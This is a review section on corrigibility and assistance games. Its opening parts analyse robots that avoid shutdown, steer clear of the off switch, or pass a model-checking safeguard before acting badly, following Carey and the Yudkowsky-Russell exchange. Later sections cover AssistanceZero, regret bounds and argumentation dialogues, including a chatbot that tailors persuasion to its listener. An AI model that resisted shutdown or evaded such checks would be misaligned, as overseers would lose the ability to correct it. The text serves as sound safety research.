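### A model with an error in it

A programming mistake can also make a robot confident. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it value the risky plan at 2 + 52θ. This robot prefers the risky plan for both values of θ. A person's instruction to shut down only gives it evidence about θ, so it has no reason to obey. With probability 0.05, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. This lowers the game's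 expected value by 2.5, which is more than the highest value any outcome can have, 2.

A similar bug in the hospital robot could record F as 8 better than Q, instead of 8 worse, when sleep matters most. The robot might then infer from the designer's veto that she cares about sleep, and it would still take the ward corridor. This does not contradict the theorem about waiting, which assumes that the robot's belief about the plan's value is correct.

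Carey tries several repairs, and each works only under further conditions:

- If programmers force the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can expect 0.9 from the game. But a faulty robot that can avoid the places where she is able to give the instruction will do so.
- If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly, and the person gets nothing.
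- If shutting down earns the robot exactly what it would have expected from carrying on, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the button costs it a little. If avoiding the button brings a small gain, for example because it can use the button's hardware for something else, it avoids the button.

Another proposed safeguard is for the robot to obey at first and check how well its model predicts the person. Carey describes a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It perfectly predicts the person's behavior while the person takes the good action, so it passes the check, and then it takes the bad action itself. Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, which would work even if the rest of the program were wrong.

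### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an agent's deference should not be based on uncertainty, because the agent can remove that uncertainty by learning. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original papers on both games.

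The off-switch game gives the robot three options. A robot that acts over a longer period can also avoid being switched off, keep learning about θ, and then act on what it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this as a limitation of their model, in which the person's decision is the only source of information. In the hospital example, letting a designer with a 20% error rate decide is worth 1.28. If the robot could ignore her and find out for certain what she wants in some other way, that would be worth 2.4, so it would prefer to do this if doing so reduced its payoff by less than 1.12.

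If the robot learns the right θ, she gets the route she wanted, but it may learn the wrong one. In the blog post's example, an agent believes that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is uncertain only about the colour. It has a reason to listen to people only until they tell it the colour.

Russell objects that this agent's prior rules out what people really want, and says designers should use a weak, broad prior instead. He also argues that "keep observing" is a plan like any other, so the robot would announce it and let the person object, unless it was already certain what she would decide. If the prior left out the true reward function but included one that gave people 99.9% of the value, they would still probably do far better than on their own.

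Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops learning when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average over the possibilities that remain. He expects this average to be far from what people want under any learning rule they can currently state. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to protect itself in advance. A rule that did lead to the right values would make the agent good, but would not make it accept correction.

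According to the blog post, the main question is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's argument about announcing plans is weaker than it looks because it assumes a person who makes no mistakes. If the designer errs a fifth of the time, the hospital robot skips the announcement at a probability of 8/9. Russell's 99.9% argument assumes that the error in the agent's final values has small effects. Carey's example shows that a single wrong sign in a program can cause a loss of 50, when the best outcome is worth 2. A broad prior keeps the robot deferential for longer and can correct many wrong first guesses, but it cannot protect against an error in the part of the model that interprets the evidence.

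### Private information and strict priorities

A robot may also know things the designer doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that even agents that assist perfectly rational people sometimes avoid shutdown in optimal play when they have private information. Suppose the robot can see that the ward is empty tonight but the designer can't. She might reasonably veto the ward corridor, and the robot would serve her better by not asking. In a deliberation dialogue, the robot could assert that the ward is empty and she could challenge the claim, but in the off-switch game it can only announce its plan, and she can only allow or stop it.

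Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a way to make an agent defer without relying on its uncertainty about θ. The agent's utility has five parts in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of the partially observable game. The ordering works like an audience in value-based argumentation that ranks obedience above everything else, so the agent obeys an instruction to stop however confident it is about the task. The hospital robot would stop when its designer told it to, even if it was sure she wanted speed. But a car that gave a toddler the same authority would also stop whenever the toddler told it to.

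## An assistance game with real players: building houses in Minecraft

Most assistance games that researchers had solved by 2025 gave the person fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting particular gemstones on a small grid. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and asked people to play it.

Exact methods cannot handle a game of this size. With 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, the number of rules the coordinator can choose from in the original reduction has about 4 × 10⁴⁰⁰ digits. Malik and colleagues' faster method avoids these rules, but it still calculates a value for every combination of state and θ.

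### A house that only one player can see

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can wait, move, place a block or break one.

The reward parameter θ is a complete house. The person sees it as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks in the world and what the person does. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked. The assistant never trains on the houses used to test it.

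The shared reward is the reduction in the number of place and break actions still needed to finish the house. A correct action adds 1 and an incorrect one subtracts 1. Some help requires little knowledge of the house. For example, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig out the inside. Adding the final decorations requires much more specific information.

Laidlaw and colleagues simplify the game by fixing a human model before they train the assistant. The person's behaviour then becomes part of the environment, and the game becomes a POMDP in which only the assistant makes choices. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* does the same for conversations, using a language model as the simulated person. The drawback is that the simulated person, unlike the teachers in the original game, does not plan around what the assistant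 will learn.

### Why standard training produced an idle assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to high reward. PPO easily learned to build houses that it could see. When the house was hidden, the assistant did almost nothing. The table gives averages over 1,000 test games with a simulated person:

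| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with modified training | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

An action that is right with probability p, and otherwise wrong, earns 2p − 1 on average, so it is worth taking only if it is more likely right than wrong. An untrained assistant's guesses are usually wrong, so early in training it mainly learns to leave the blocks alone, and then it gets no practice at guessing better.

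The reward is also noisy, because it includes the results of the person's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly, and because a sensible guess can still be wrong. PPO has to use this signal to learn both what the person wants and how to help.

The modified version did slightly better, partly because it rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by preventing the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The shared reward removes that incentive but makes learning harder.

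### Predicting the house, then planning

The new algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates prediction from planning. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move from the rules, but the Minecraft assistant cannot, because the reward depends on the hidden house and the next state on what the person does.

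AssistanceZero's network therefore makes four predictions from the history of the game:

- which actions are promising for the assistant
- how much reward the rest of the game will bring
- which type of block the house has at each location
- what the person will do next.

To choose an action, the assistant simulates possible continuations of the game. In each one, it picks an action for itself, draws the person's action from the network's prediction and works out the new state. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses:

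R̂(h, a^H, a^R) = Σ R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) · p̂(θ | h′)

Here h is the history before the two actions, h′ is the history after them, and p̂ is the network's prediction of the house. This is the usual expected-utility calculation, with a learned prediction in place of an exact application of Bayes' rule. The assistant can store ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, though it could not store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The 11,000 location probabilities are enough to estimate the reward of a step, because each block contributes to the reward separately.

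During training, the program has access to the true house and can correct the network's prediction directly, instead of waiting for the reward to show whether a guess was good. Training took about 8.2 million steps of play, with 100 simulated continuations for each decision. After training, the assistant used about 20 per decision, which an ordinary gaming graphics card could run in real time. It did just as well with no simulations, building 27.3% of the house, so they mattered mainly for training.

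The assistant needed memory because the current arrangement of blocks doesn't show everything the person's actions have revealed about the house. In a smaller test, an assistant whose network could not remember earlier steps built nothing useful.

### Eight models of a player

An assistant trained with a simulated person may be useless to a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds:

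- Two models learned by reinforcement learning to build the house for maximum reward. One used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates a noisily rational person, and the other used AlphaZero.
- Three models learned by imitating people. The data came from 18 games by five people, half of them played alone and half with a human assistant. One model used the first half, one the second half and one all 18 games.
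- Three models used a method called piKL, which combines each imitation model with a search for reward. It looks for actions that earn a high reward without straying too far from what people tend to do.

Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts people. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the action that the person actually took, so lower is better. The table shows the two reward-maximising models and the best predictor of each other kind, tested on people playing alone:

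| Human model | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If these are natural logarithms, a score of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 15%, and 12.23 means about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than guessing at random among 20,000 actions. The PPO model made confident but wrong predictions about people, who build much more slowly than it does.

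The imitation model predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated over a long game. The piKL model predicted almost as well and built at about the same pace as real people. It plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it does not choose actions to teach the assistant.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants, and the two reward-maximising models produced the worst. This is evidence against training an assistant with a reward-maximising human model, even one with some randomness added, although the test partners were simulated.

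### Sixteen people and three assistants

For the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the piKL model in the table to a fine-tuned assistant, whose training resembled the early stages of training a chatbot. The fine-tuned assistant's network first learned from 10,000 games by a simulated person to predict building actions without seeing the blueprint, and then learned to imitate a human assistant. In tests with a simulated person, the fine-tuned assistant built 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26.0%.

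Sixteen people took part, each with a different house that no assistant had seen before. Laidlaw and colleagues explain on the project's website that the human expert who served as the third assistant could not see the blueprint either. Each participant built their house five times, first alone for practice and then under four conditions in random order. Participants did not know which assistant they were playing with.

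| Condition | Average helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | – |
| Fine-tuned assistant | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of place and break actions that participants needed, compared with building alone.

The study is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for real people, but the fine-tuned assistant was a weak comparison because it had only nine games with a human assistant to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply because a judge would have to compare single actions. More than half of these actions are just movement, and it is difficult to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

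The participants also had an exact blueprint, which they had already followed at least once, so the study tested whether an assistant can infer a goal that the person knows perfectly. It could not test how an assistant helps someone who works out what she wants along the way, as the designer did in the deliberation about night deliveries.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes that assistants instead aim to increase the person's ability to bring about the changes she wants. In an 18-person study, participants preferred an assistant trained this way to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and the assistant made 38% fewer suggestions.

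### Breaking a block and stating an objection

Participants were impressed by how well AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one game, it built the walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped break the rest, though nobody had programmed it to respond this way.

An invented example shows how the person breaking one block can change the assistant's plan for many others. Suppose the assistant assigns probability 0.8 to the top row of a wall being correct. Breaking a block in that row would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the assistant leaves the row alone. Then the person breaks one of its blocks. If she would do this with probability 0.2 when the row is wrong but only 0.01 when it is correct, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the row is correct to 0.17. Breaking each remaining block would now earn about 0.67 on average.

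This works because most walls have an even top. If the person had wanted a gap for a window, the same action could have led the assistant to destroy a correct wall. She would then have had to put a block back and hope that the assistant interpreted this correctly.

In a persuasion dialogue, she could say that the wall is too high because the roof starts at the third row. The assistant would then know which blocks her objection covers. It could also question her reason, for example by pointing out that the roof on the other side starts at the fourth row. When she only breaks a block, the assistant has to infer which blocks she objects to from its own expectations about houses.

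The same problem arises if the hospital robot's designer turns it round at the ward door. She might be objecting to the ward corridor in general, to using it at night, or to the robot's load of laundry. Saying "Not *ward*, since *beeps*" would be more precise, and she would also be telling the robot what would have to change before it could use the corridor. But turning the robot round takes a second and works even if she cannot explain what is wrong.

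Some evidence suggests that language and physical corrections work well together. *QuickLAP* (2025) tested how accurately a robot could learn the weights in a person's reward function during a manipulation task. The error was 0.102 with physical corrections alone and 0.044 with both corrections and language. A version that updated its estimate from language alone did about as well, at 0.043, but its language model had also received a description of the physical correction.

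A correction can also mislead a robot if it doesn't fit any of the goals the robot considers possible. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes an earlier safeguard that gives a correction less weight when the robot's current hypothesis explains it poorly. This prevents some false conclusions, but the robot then learns least from a person whose wishes it has failed to anticipate.

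### Learning a convention from scratch

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find the best policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what efficient algorithms can guarantee in a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round, the person sees a new θ and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They start with no shared language, so they must learn by playing what her actions mean.

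Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The best pair is the one that would have earned the most over all rounds, and α is the fraction of its reward that the players aim for. For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the algorithms' regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least about 63% of what the best pair would. If the players agree before they start on a code for announcing policy changes, the bound improves to √T.

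A hospital robot with two unlabelled buttons shows why doing better is hard. Suppose the staff have six equally common needs, and the robot can link each button to one routine:

| Routine | Needs it serves |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Linking the buttons to A and B serves all six needs. An algorithm that starts with the most useful single routine chooses C and can then serve only five. Checking every pair is easy here, but 100 routines and ten buttons give about 17 trillion combinations.

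This is the maximum coverage problem: choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any coverage problem can be turned into an assistance game like the one with the buttons. The elements become values of θ, the sets become the assistant's actions, and the person's actions serve only as signals. An efficient learning algorithm with a better factor would therefore exceed Feige's limit for coverage problems. This would imply that RP = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

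The 63% factor is achievable because routines, unlike questions, have diminishing returns. Each extra routine adds less when the others already serve many needs.

In these one-round games, the hard part is finding a good convention for both players. If the person's policy is fixed, the assistant can calculate its best response efficiently. Laidlaw and colleagues also fix the person's policy, but their games last up to 1,500 steps, so finding the best response is still hard.

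The learning algorithms are demanding for the person, who has to follow a procedure that calculates a good pair of policies from all her past values of θ, and change her own policy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant has the simpler task of learning which response to each of her actions gives the highest reward, and adjusting when that changes. But it has to find out the reward after every round, so somebody must tell the hospital robot how good each delivery was.

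The guarantee also requires that the sequence of θs not depend on how the players act. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an opponent can choose each θ in response to earlier rounds, no learning algorithm can keep regret low in every game. In one game with four possible wishes and three signals, the players lose at least a quarter of a point per round compared with the best fixed pair, however long they play. A real person does not change her wishes to defeat her assistant, so this bound is probably too pessimistic for her. But the guarantee does not cover the hospital robot's designer, because she narrowed her goal to urgent parcels after the robot told her how long the outer corridor would take.

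## Argument dialogues run with people and with language models

In the deliberation about night deliveries, the hospital robot could raise its own points instead of just obeying its designer. Azhar and Sklar (2016), in *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making in a human-robot team*, tested with 60 people whether a team does better when its robot can do this. As far as they knew, nobody had tried formal argument dialogues between people and physical robots before.

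### A treasure hunt with two robots

In their game, a robot searches an arena for hidden objects. Its human partner sits elsewhere and sees only a map and the pictures the robot sends. The team earns points for identifying objects correctly and loses them for mistakes. Taking and sending pictures uses the robot's energy, as does moving, so it cannot search everywhere. The team has to decide which rooms to visit, in what order, and whether a picture shows a treasure.

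Each participant played with two robots, Mary and Fiona. Mary obeyed the participant's commands, while Fiona made its own plan and had to reach agreement with the participant before acting. Half the participants played with Fiona first. Twenty-seven people used physical robots and 33 used simulated ones, and nearly all were undergraduates.

Fiona chose a type of dialogue by comparing its own view of a statement, b, with what it took the participant's view to be. The method comes from Sklar and Azhar (2015), in *Argumentation-Based Dialogue Games for Shared Control in Human-Robot Systems*:

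| | Participant seems to believe b | Participant seems to believe not-b | Participant seems to have no view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot believes b | No dialogue | Persuasion | Information-seeking |
| Robot believes not-b | Persuasion | No dialogue | Information-seeking |
| Robot has no view | Information-seeking | Information-seeking | Inquiry |

Fiona could not observe a participant's beliefs, so it inferred them from the participant's commitment store, assuming that people tell the truth. During a dialogue it could use the participant's statements in its own reasoning without accepting them, and it revised its own beliefs only after the dialogue ended.

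In one game, a participant wanted to visit rooms 3, 4, 6 and 5 in that order, while the robot Fiona's route planner produced the order 4, 5, 6 and 3. Fiona opened a persuasion dialogue by stating its plan. The participant could click to agree, disagree or ask why, and chose to ask why. Fiona replied that its route had a lower cost, and the participant agreed. If the participant had disagreed, Fiona would have followed the participant's plan. Azhar and Sklar let people make the final decision partly because people are legally responsible for what their robots do.

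In this dialogue, the participant could ask for a reason but could not give one. Someone with a good reason for starting in room 3 could only have clicked "Disagree", and Fiona would have obeyed without receiving that reason.

The next table compares the two robots on all ten measures. The F statistic is large when the difference between the robots is large relative to the variation in each robot's results. If the choice of robot made no difference, a value above 6.9 would occur less than 1% of the time.

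| Measure | Fiona compared with Mary | F |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent deciding on a plan | Longer | 55.3 |
| Time spent carrying it out | Shorter | 24.3 |
| Distance travelled | Shorter | 27.3 |
| Score | Higher | 15.0 |
| Trust in the robot | Higher | 52.5 |
| Understanding of the task | Higher | 21.4 |
| Ease of collaboration | Higher | 18.5 |
| Perceived success | No significant difference | 4.3 |
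| Effort of communicating | No significant difference | 0.7 |
| Mental demand | No significant difference | 0.2 |

Azhar and Sklar expected participants to find Fiona harder to work with. The ratings did not show this, and most participants preferred Fiona for both simple and complex tasks. They scored higher with Fiona but did not feel significantly more successful. The measure of time spent carrying out a plan starts when the robot begins to move, so it excludes the extra time participants spent deciding with Fiona.

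Fiona's advantage may have come from its route planner rather than the arguing. Participants playing with Mary had to choose the order of the rooms from a map, without distance estimates. With Fiona, they could adopt a route that a program had already optimised. A robot that displayed the length of each route and then followed the participant's choice might have done just as well, but the study did not include one.

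Both players also wanted the same thing, a high score, so they could disagree only about how to get it. A dialogue like Fiona's could help the hospital robot and its designer work out which corridor is faster. The study provides no evidence about whether such a dialogue could help them decide if speed matters more than the patients' sleep.

### Choosing arguments to suit the listener

Fiona argued for a route on the basis of its cost, whatever the participant cared about. By contrast, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, built a chatbot that chooses its arguments to suit the listener. The topic was whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year. The chatbot asks for the participant's opinion and argues for the opposite. At each turn, the participant selects counterarguments from a list, and the chatbot answers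 with its own. Hadoux and colleagues wrote the chatbot's 146 arguments by hand from material in newspapers and online forums.

The chatbot's model of the listener has two parts. The first estimates how strongly the listener believes each argument, based on ratings by groups of 80 people. The second estimates which concerns, such as fairness or student finances, matter most to the listener. For the second part, Hadoux and colleagues asked 110 people to rank the concerns and trained a program to predict the rankings from personality, age and similar information.

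The model also predicts how beliefs change during the dialogue. If the listener believes at least one counterargument to a claim more than she doubts it, the model multiplies her belief in the claim by 1 − b for each counterargument, where b is her belief in that counterargument. For example, if the hospital robot's designer believed *ward* to degree 0.8 and then heard a counterargument that she believed to degree 0.6, the model would lower her belief in *ward* to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A successful defence restores some of the lost belief.

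Before replying, the chatbot runs 1,000 simulations of how the dialogue might continue. It looks for the reply that leads to the highest reward:

reward = concern score × predicted final belief in the chatbot's claim

The concern score lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the chatbot's arguments address concerns that matter more to the listener than those in the arguments it passed over. With a concern score of 0.75 and a predicted belief of 0.8, the reward is 0.6.

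AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, also simulates what a person will do next, but its reward depends on what that person wants to build. The chatbot argues for a claim that was fixed before the dialogue started and that the participant has just rejected. It uses probability to win the argument, and learns about the listener's concerns for that purpose. A hospital robot built like the chatbot might infer that its designer cares about sleep, then promote the ward corridor by telling her that a shorter trip makes less noise.

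Hadoux and colleagues compared the strategic chatbot with one that picked its counterarguments at random. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from −3 to 3 before and after the dialogue:

| | Strategic chatbot (126 people) | Random chatbot (119 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the chatbot's claim | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
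| Moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |

The change in belief was statistically significant for the strategic chatbot but not for the random one. Hadoux and colleagues take this as evidence that tailoring arguments works, but it is weak evidence because the two averages differ by only 0.023 on a scale six points wide. The journal version, also called *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion*, adds that participants' final beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. Its abstract no longer calls the strategic chatbot "superior".

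Answering every objection did not ensure success either. The strategic chatbot answered every objection in 83% of its dialogues. It would win all of those dialogues under Dung's rules, yet 37.5% of the participants in them moved away from its claim.

The lists of counterarguments were sometimes too short. In about one dialogue in six, a participant chose the option "None apply to me and I disagree with the statement" at least once. The hospital robot's designer would face the same problem if she wanted to make an exception for urgent parcels and nobody had put that on the list. Hadoux and colleagues mention a 2020 chatbot by Chalaguine and Hunter that let people type their arguments and matched each one to the closest in a collection of over 1,000. The chatbot could therefore respond only to points that somebody had already stored.

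### Language models under Prakken's rules

The treasure hunt and the tuition-fee chatbot used buttons and lists to avoid interpreting ordinary language. Language models can turn free text into formal moves, which removes much of this obstacle. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) used language models to run typed debates under rules adapted from Prakken's 2006 review. Besides the five common moves, debaters can use "question" to ask for the other side's view without demanding a reason.

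A turn contains up to five sentences. After each turn, the program takes three steps:

1. A language model labels every sentence as one of the six moves, using the two previous turns as context.
2. The program updates the speaker's commitment store. A language model judges whether a new statement is already there in different words.
3. A language model checks whether the speaker has conceded the opponent's opening claim or retracted their own. If so, the debate ends and the speaker loses.

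The rules also limit how a debater may reply to each move. Robinson and colleagues applied these limits to the models in different ways. In the simplest set-up, the model just received the rules in its instructions. In the second, a fixed table determined which types of reply were allowed. The model then wrote three candidate sentences of each type in separate calls, and chose among them in another call. The third set-up added examples from a database of political arguments. Human debaters saw the allowed types of reply and wrote whatever they liked.

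Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium in all three set-ups, alongside 13 computer science students. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and that of Mistral Medium from May 2025, so the results may be weak evidence about current models. The 192 debates were about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Models debated each other in 144 of them, students debated models in 36, and students debated each other in 12.

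The study measured how well the models recognised moves, but not how often they broke the rules when making their own. On a test of 60 sentences, all three models scored between 0.60 and 0.62 on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed moves and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect labelling. Much of the error came from confusing "why" with "question". When Robinson and colleagues left "why" out of the test, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78.

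The labelling instructions may have contributed to this confusion. Under one rule, any demand for a justification is a "why", while under another, a question without the word "why" is a "question". If the hospital robot's designer asked "What makes the outer corridor better?", both rules would apply. The robot would have to give a reason or retract its claim if this were labelled a "why", but could repeat the claim if it were labelled a "question".

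Robinson and colleagues then ranked the 22 debaters, counting each model in each set-up separately. One ranking used the results of the debates. The other used the judgements of 3,234 people, who read pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. The table gives each model's place with readers first and its place by debate results second:

| Set-up | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Mistral Medium |
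|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3rd, 4th | 9th, 12th | 8th, 2nd |
| Several calls and a table of allowed replies | 5th, 11th | 4th, 3rd | 7th, 8th |
| The same with a database of arguments | 1st, 13th | 2nd, 14th | 6th, 5th |

The models took the first nine places in the readers' ranking. By debate results, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. The clearest failures were GPT-4o and Grok 3 with the database, which readers found the most persuasive of all but which had the worst debate results of any model.

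Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' polished style does not reliably come with sound arguments. They suggest a sharper contrast with people than the results support. Ranked by debate results, the models placed 8th on average and the students about 14th, and students filled all of the last eight places. The study also includes no significance tests. The database did not hurt every model, since Mistral Medium did better with it than with the second set-up.

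Debate results are also a doubtful measure of logic. The program did not keep Prakken's running score, so a debater could always get a draw by refusing to concede. Each model also judged for itself whether it had conceded. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may concede more readily than others, and suggest comparing the results with a neutral judge's.

Free text would solve the problem of the short list for the hospital robot's designer. She could type "Take the ward corridor, but only for blood samples", even if no programmer had thought of blood samples. But her commitment store would then depend on how a language model interpreted her words, whereas clicking a button specifies her move exactly. If she typed "Fine, go round the outside tonight", the model might record that she had given up the ward corridor for good, and the dialogue would end. Before acting on a typed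 reply, the robot would need to show her the new entry in her store and let her correct it.

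## Dialogue games that also learn a preference model

When the hospital robot's designer gives a reason, she reveals something about her general preferences as well as about the point in dispute. A commitment store records her words but doesn't help the robot predict what she will want in other cases. *A Dialogue Game for Recommendation with Adaptive Preference Models* (Labreuche, Maudet and colleagues, 2015) describes a game that uses reasons both to argue the point and to predict preferences. A system recommends a ranking of options and the user argues with it. The kind of reason the user gives determines how the system models her preferences from then on.

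### Four bikes and four models

In their example, the user has to rank four bikes, a to d, for a city's bike-sharing scheme. At the start, the system knows only how the bikes compare on each of five criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | d | a | c | b |
| Lightness | d | a | b | c |
| Looks | b | c | a | d |
| Gears | c | b | a | d |
| Size | b | a | c | d |

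The system can combine these comparisons in four ways. A simple majority ranks one bike above another if it is better on more criteria. A weighted majority also counts criteria, but gives important ones more weight. The mean model adds up scores that can reflect how large the differences are. A weighted sum first multiplies each score by the importance of its criterion.

The system always uses the least demanding model that can take account of everything the user has told it:

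| What the user has said so far | Model |
|---|---|
| Only how the bikes compare on each criterion | Simple majority |
| Also how important some criteria are | Weighted majority |
| Also that a bike is good, average or bad on some criterion | Mean |
| Both of these additions | Weighted sum |

Designers can add other models, such as one with a veto, where a very bad result on one criterion can rule out an option. Labreuche and colleagues require that for any two models, the family also contains one that has only the properties they share and accepts exactly the statements they both accept. This requirement is meant to ensure that there is always exactly one least demanding model.

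### Seventeen turns

The system starts with a simple majority and recommends the order b, a, c, d. The user asks why b is better than a, and the system answers that b wins on three of the five criteria: looks, gears and size. She still prefers a. When the system asks why, she says a is better on price and lightness, which are very important.

A simple majority cannot give some criteria more weight than others, so the system switches to a weighted majority, in which price and lightness count 2 each and the other criteria count 1 each. Bike a now beats b by 4 to 3, as the user wanted. But d also beats every other bike by 4 to 3, because it is the best on both important criteria. The order becomes d, a, b, c, which moves d from last to first.

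The user agrees that b is better than c. The system then asks whether d is better than a. She says no, and explains that d is bad on looks, gears and size. Neither majority model can use this information, so the system switches to a weighted sum. On each criterion, a bike scores 1 for every bike it beats, or 3 if the beaten bike is bad on that criterion. The scores for price and lightness count double:

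| Bike | Price (doubled) | Lightness (doubled) | Looks | Gears | Size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 18 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| d | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The user accepts that c is better than d and that a is better than b. The system didn't need to ask about a and b, because she had already stated this preference at turn 4. At turn 17 the system announces a, b, c, d as the final ranking.

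The system needed both of her reasons. If she had said only that d was bad on three criteria, the mean model would have given b 15 points, a 14, c 13 and d 6, which is the ranking she had objected to at the start.

The user's first reason was about a and b, but the bike system's interpretation of it also moved d to the top. The Minecraft assistant generalized in a similar way when it removed the rest of a row after a person broke one block. But the bike system asks about d before it settles on a ranking, so the user can correct the mistake with another reason.

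### A limit on the number of moves

After each round, the system declares failure if the user has neither accepted a new comparison nor supplied new information. It also declares failure if her information is inconsistent, for example if she has called price both very important and unimportant. Otherwise it updates the ranking and proposes a comparison she has not yet accepted. The dialogue succeeds when she has accepted all the comparisons.

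Every round must therefore make progress, and there is only so much progress to make. Labreuche and colleagues prove that the number of moves is at most

7|P| + 2|O|(|O| − 1) + 1

where |P| is the number of statements that make up the user's preferences and |O| is the number of options.

The paper does not give this limit for the bike example, but it is easy to calculate. Five criteria with six pairs of bikes each give 30 comparisons, and the user adds two statements about importance. The paper's list of her preferences includes only one "bad" rating for d, which makes 33 statements and a limit of 7 × 33 + 2 × 4 × 3 + 1 = 256 moves. But she gives three such ratings in the dialogue, and the final ranking depends on all of them. Including all three makes 35 statements and raises the limit to 270. The actual dialogue is far shorter, partly because the system starts with 30 of the statements.

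The proof assumes only that the system follows its own rules. An obstructive user can make the dialogue fail but cannot keep it going forever, as Prakken worried such a user could do in a persuasion dialogue.

### What success and failure show

The main theorem concerns the quality of the result. It makes two assumptions about the user:

- Her preferences are consistent and fit one of the models in the family, and whatever the system knows at the start is correct.
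- She argues consistently. She contradicts the system's conclusion exactly when her own preferences imply the opposite. She accepts an argument if her preferences support the conclusion and the stated reasons would be enough for her. If she agrees with the conclusion but not with the reasons, she gives better ones.

Under these assumptions, the dialogue always ends in success, and the final ranking is the one that her preferences produce. The system may not discover every property of her preferences, but any that it attributes to her are correct. The proof rules out both kinds of failure because her information comes from a consistent set and, whenever she is dissatisfied, she has a reason that the system does not yet know.

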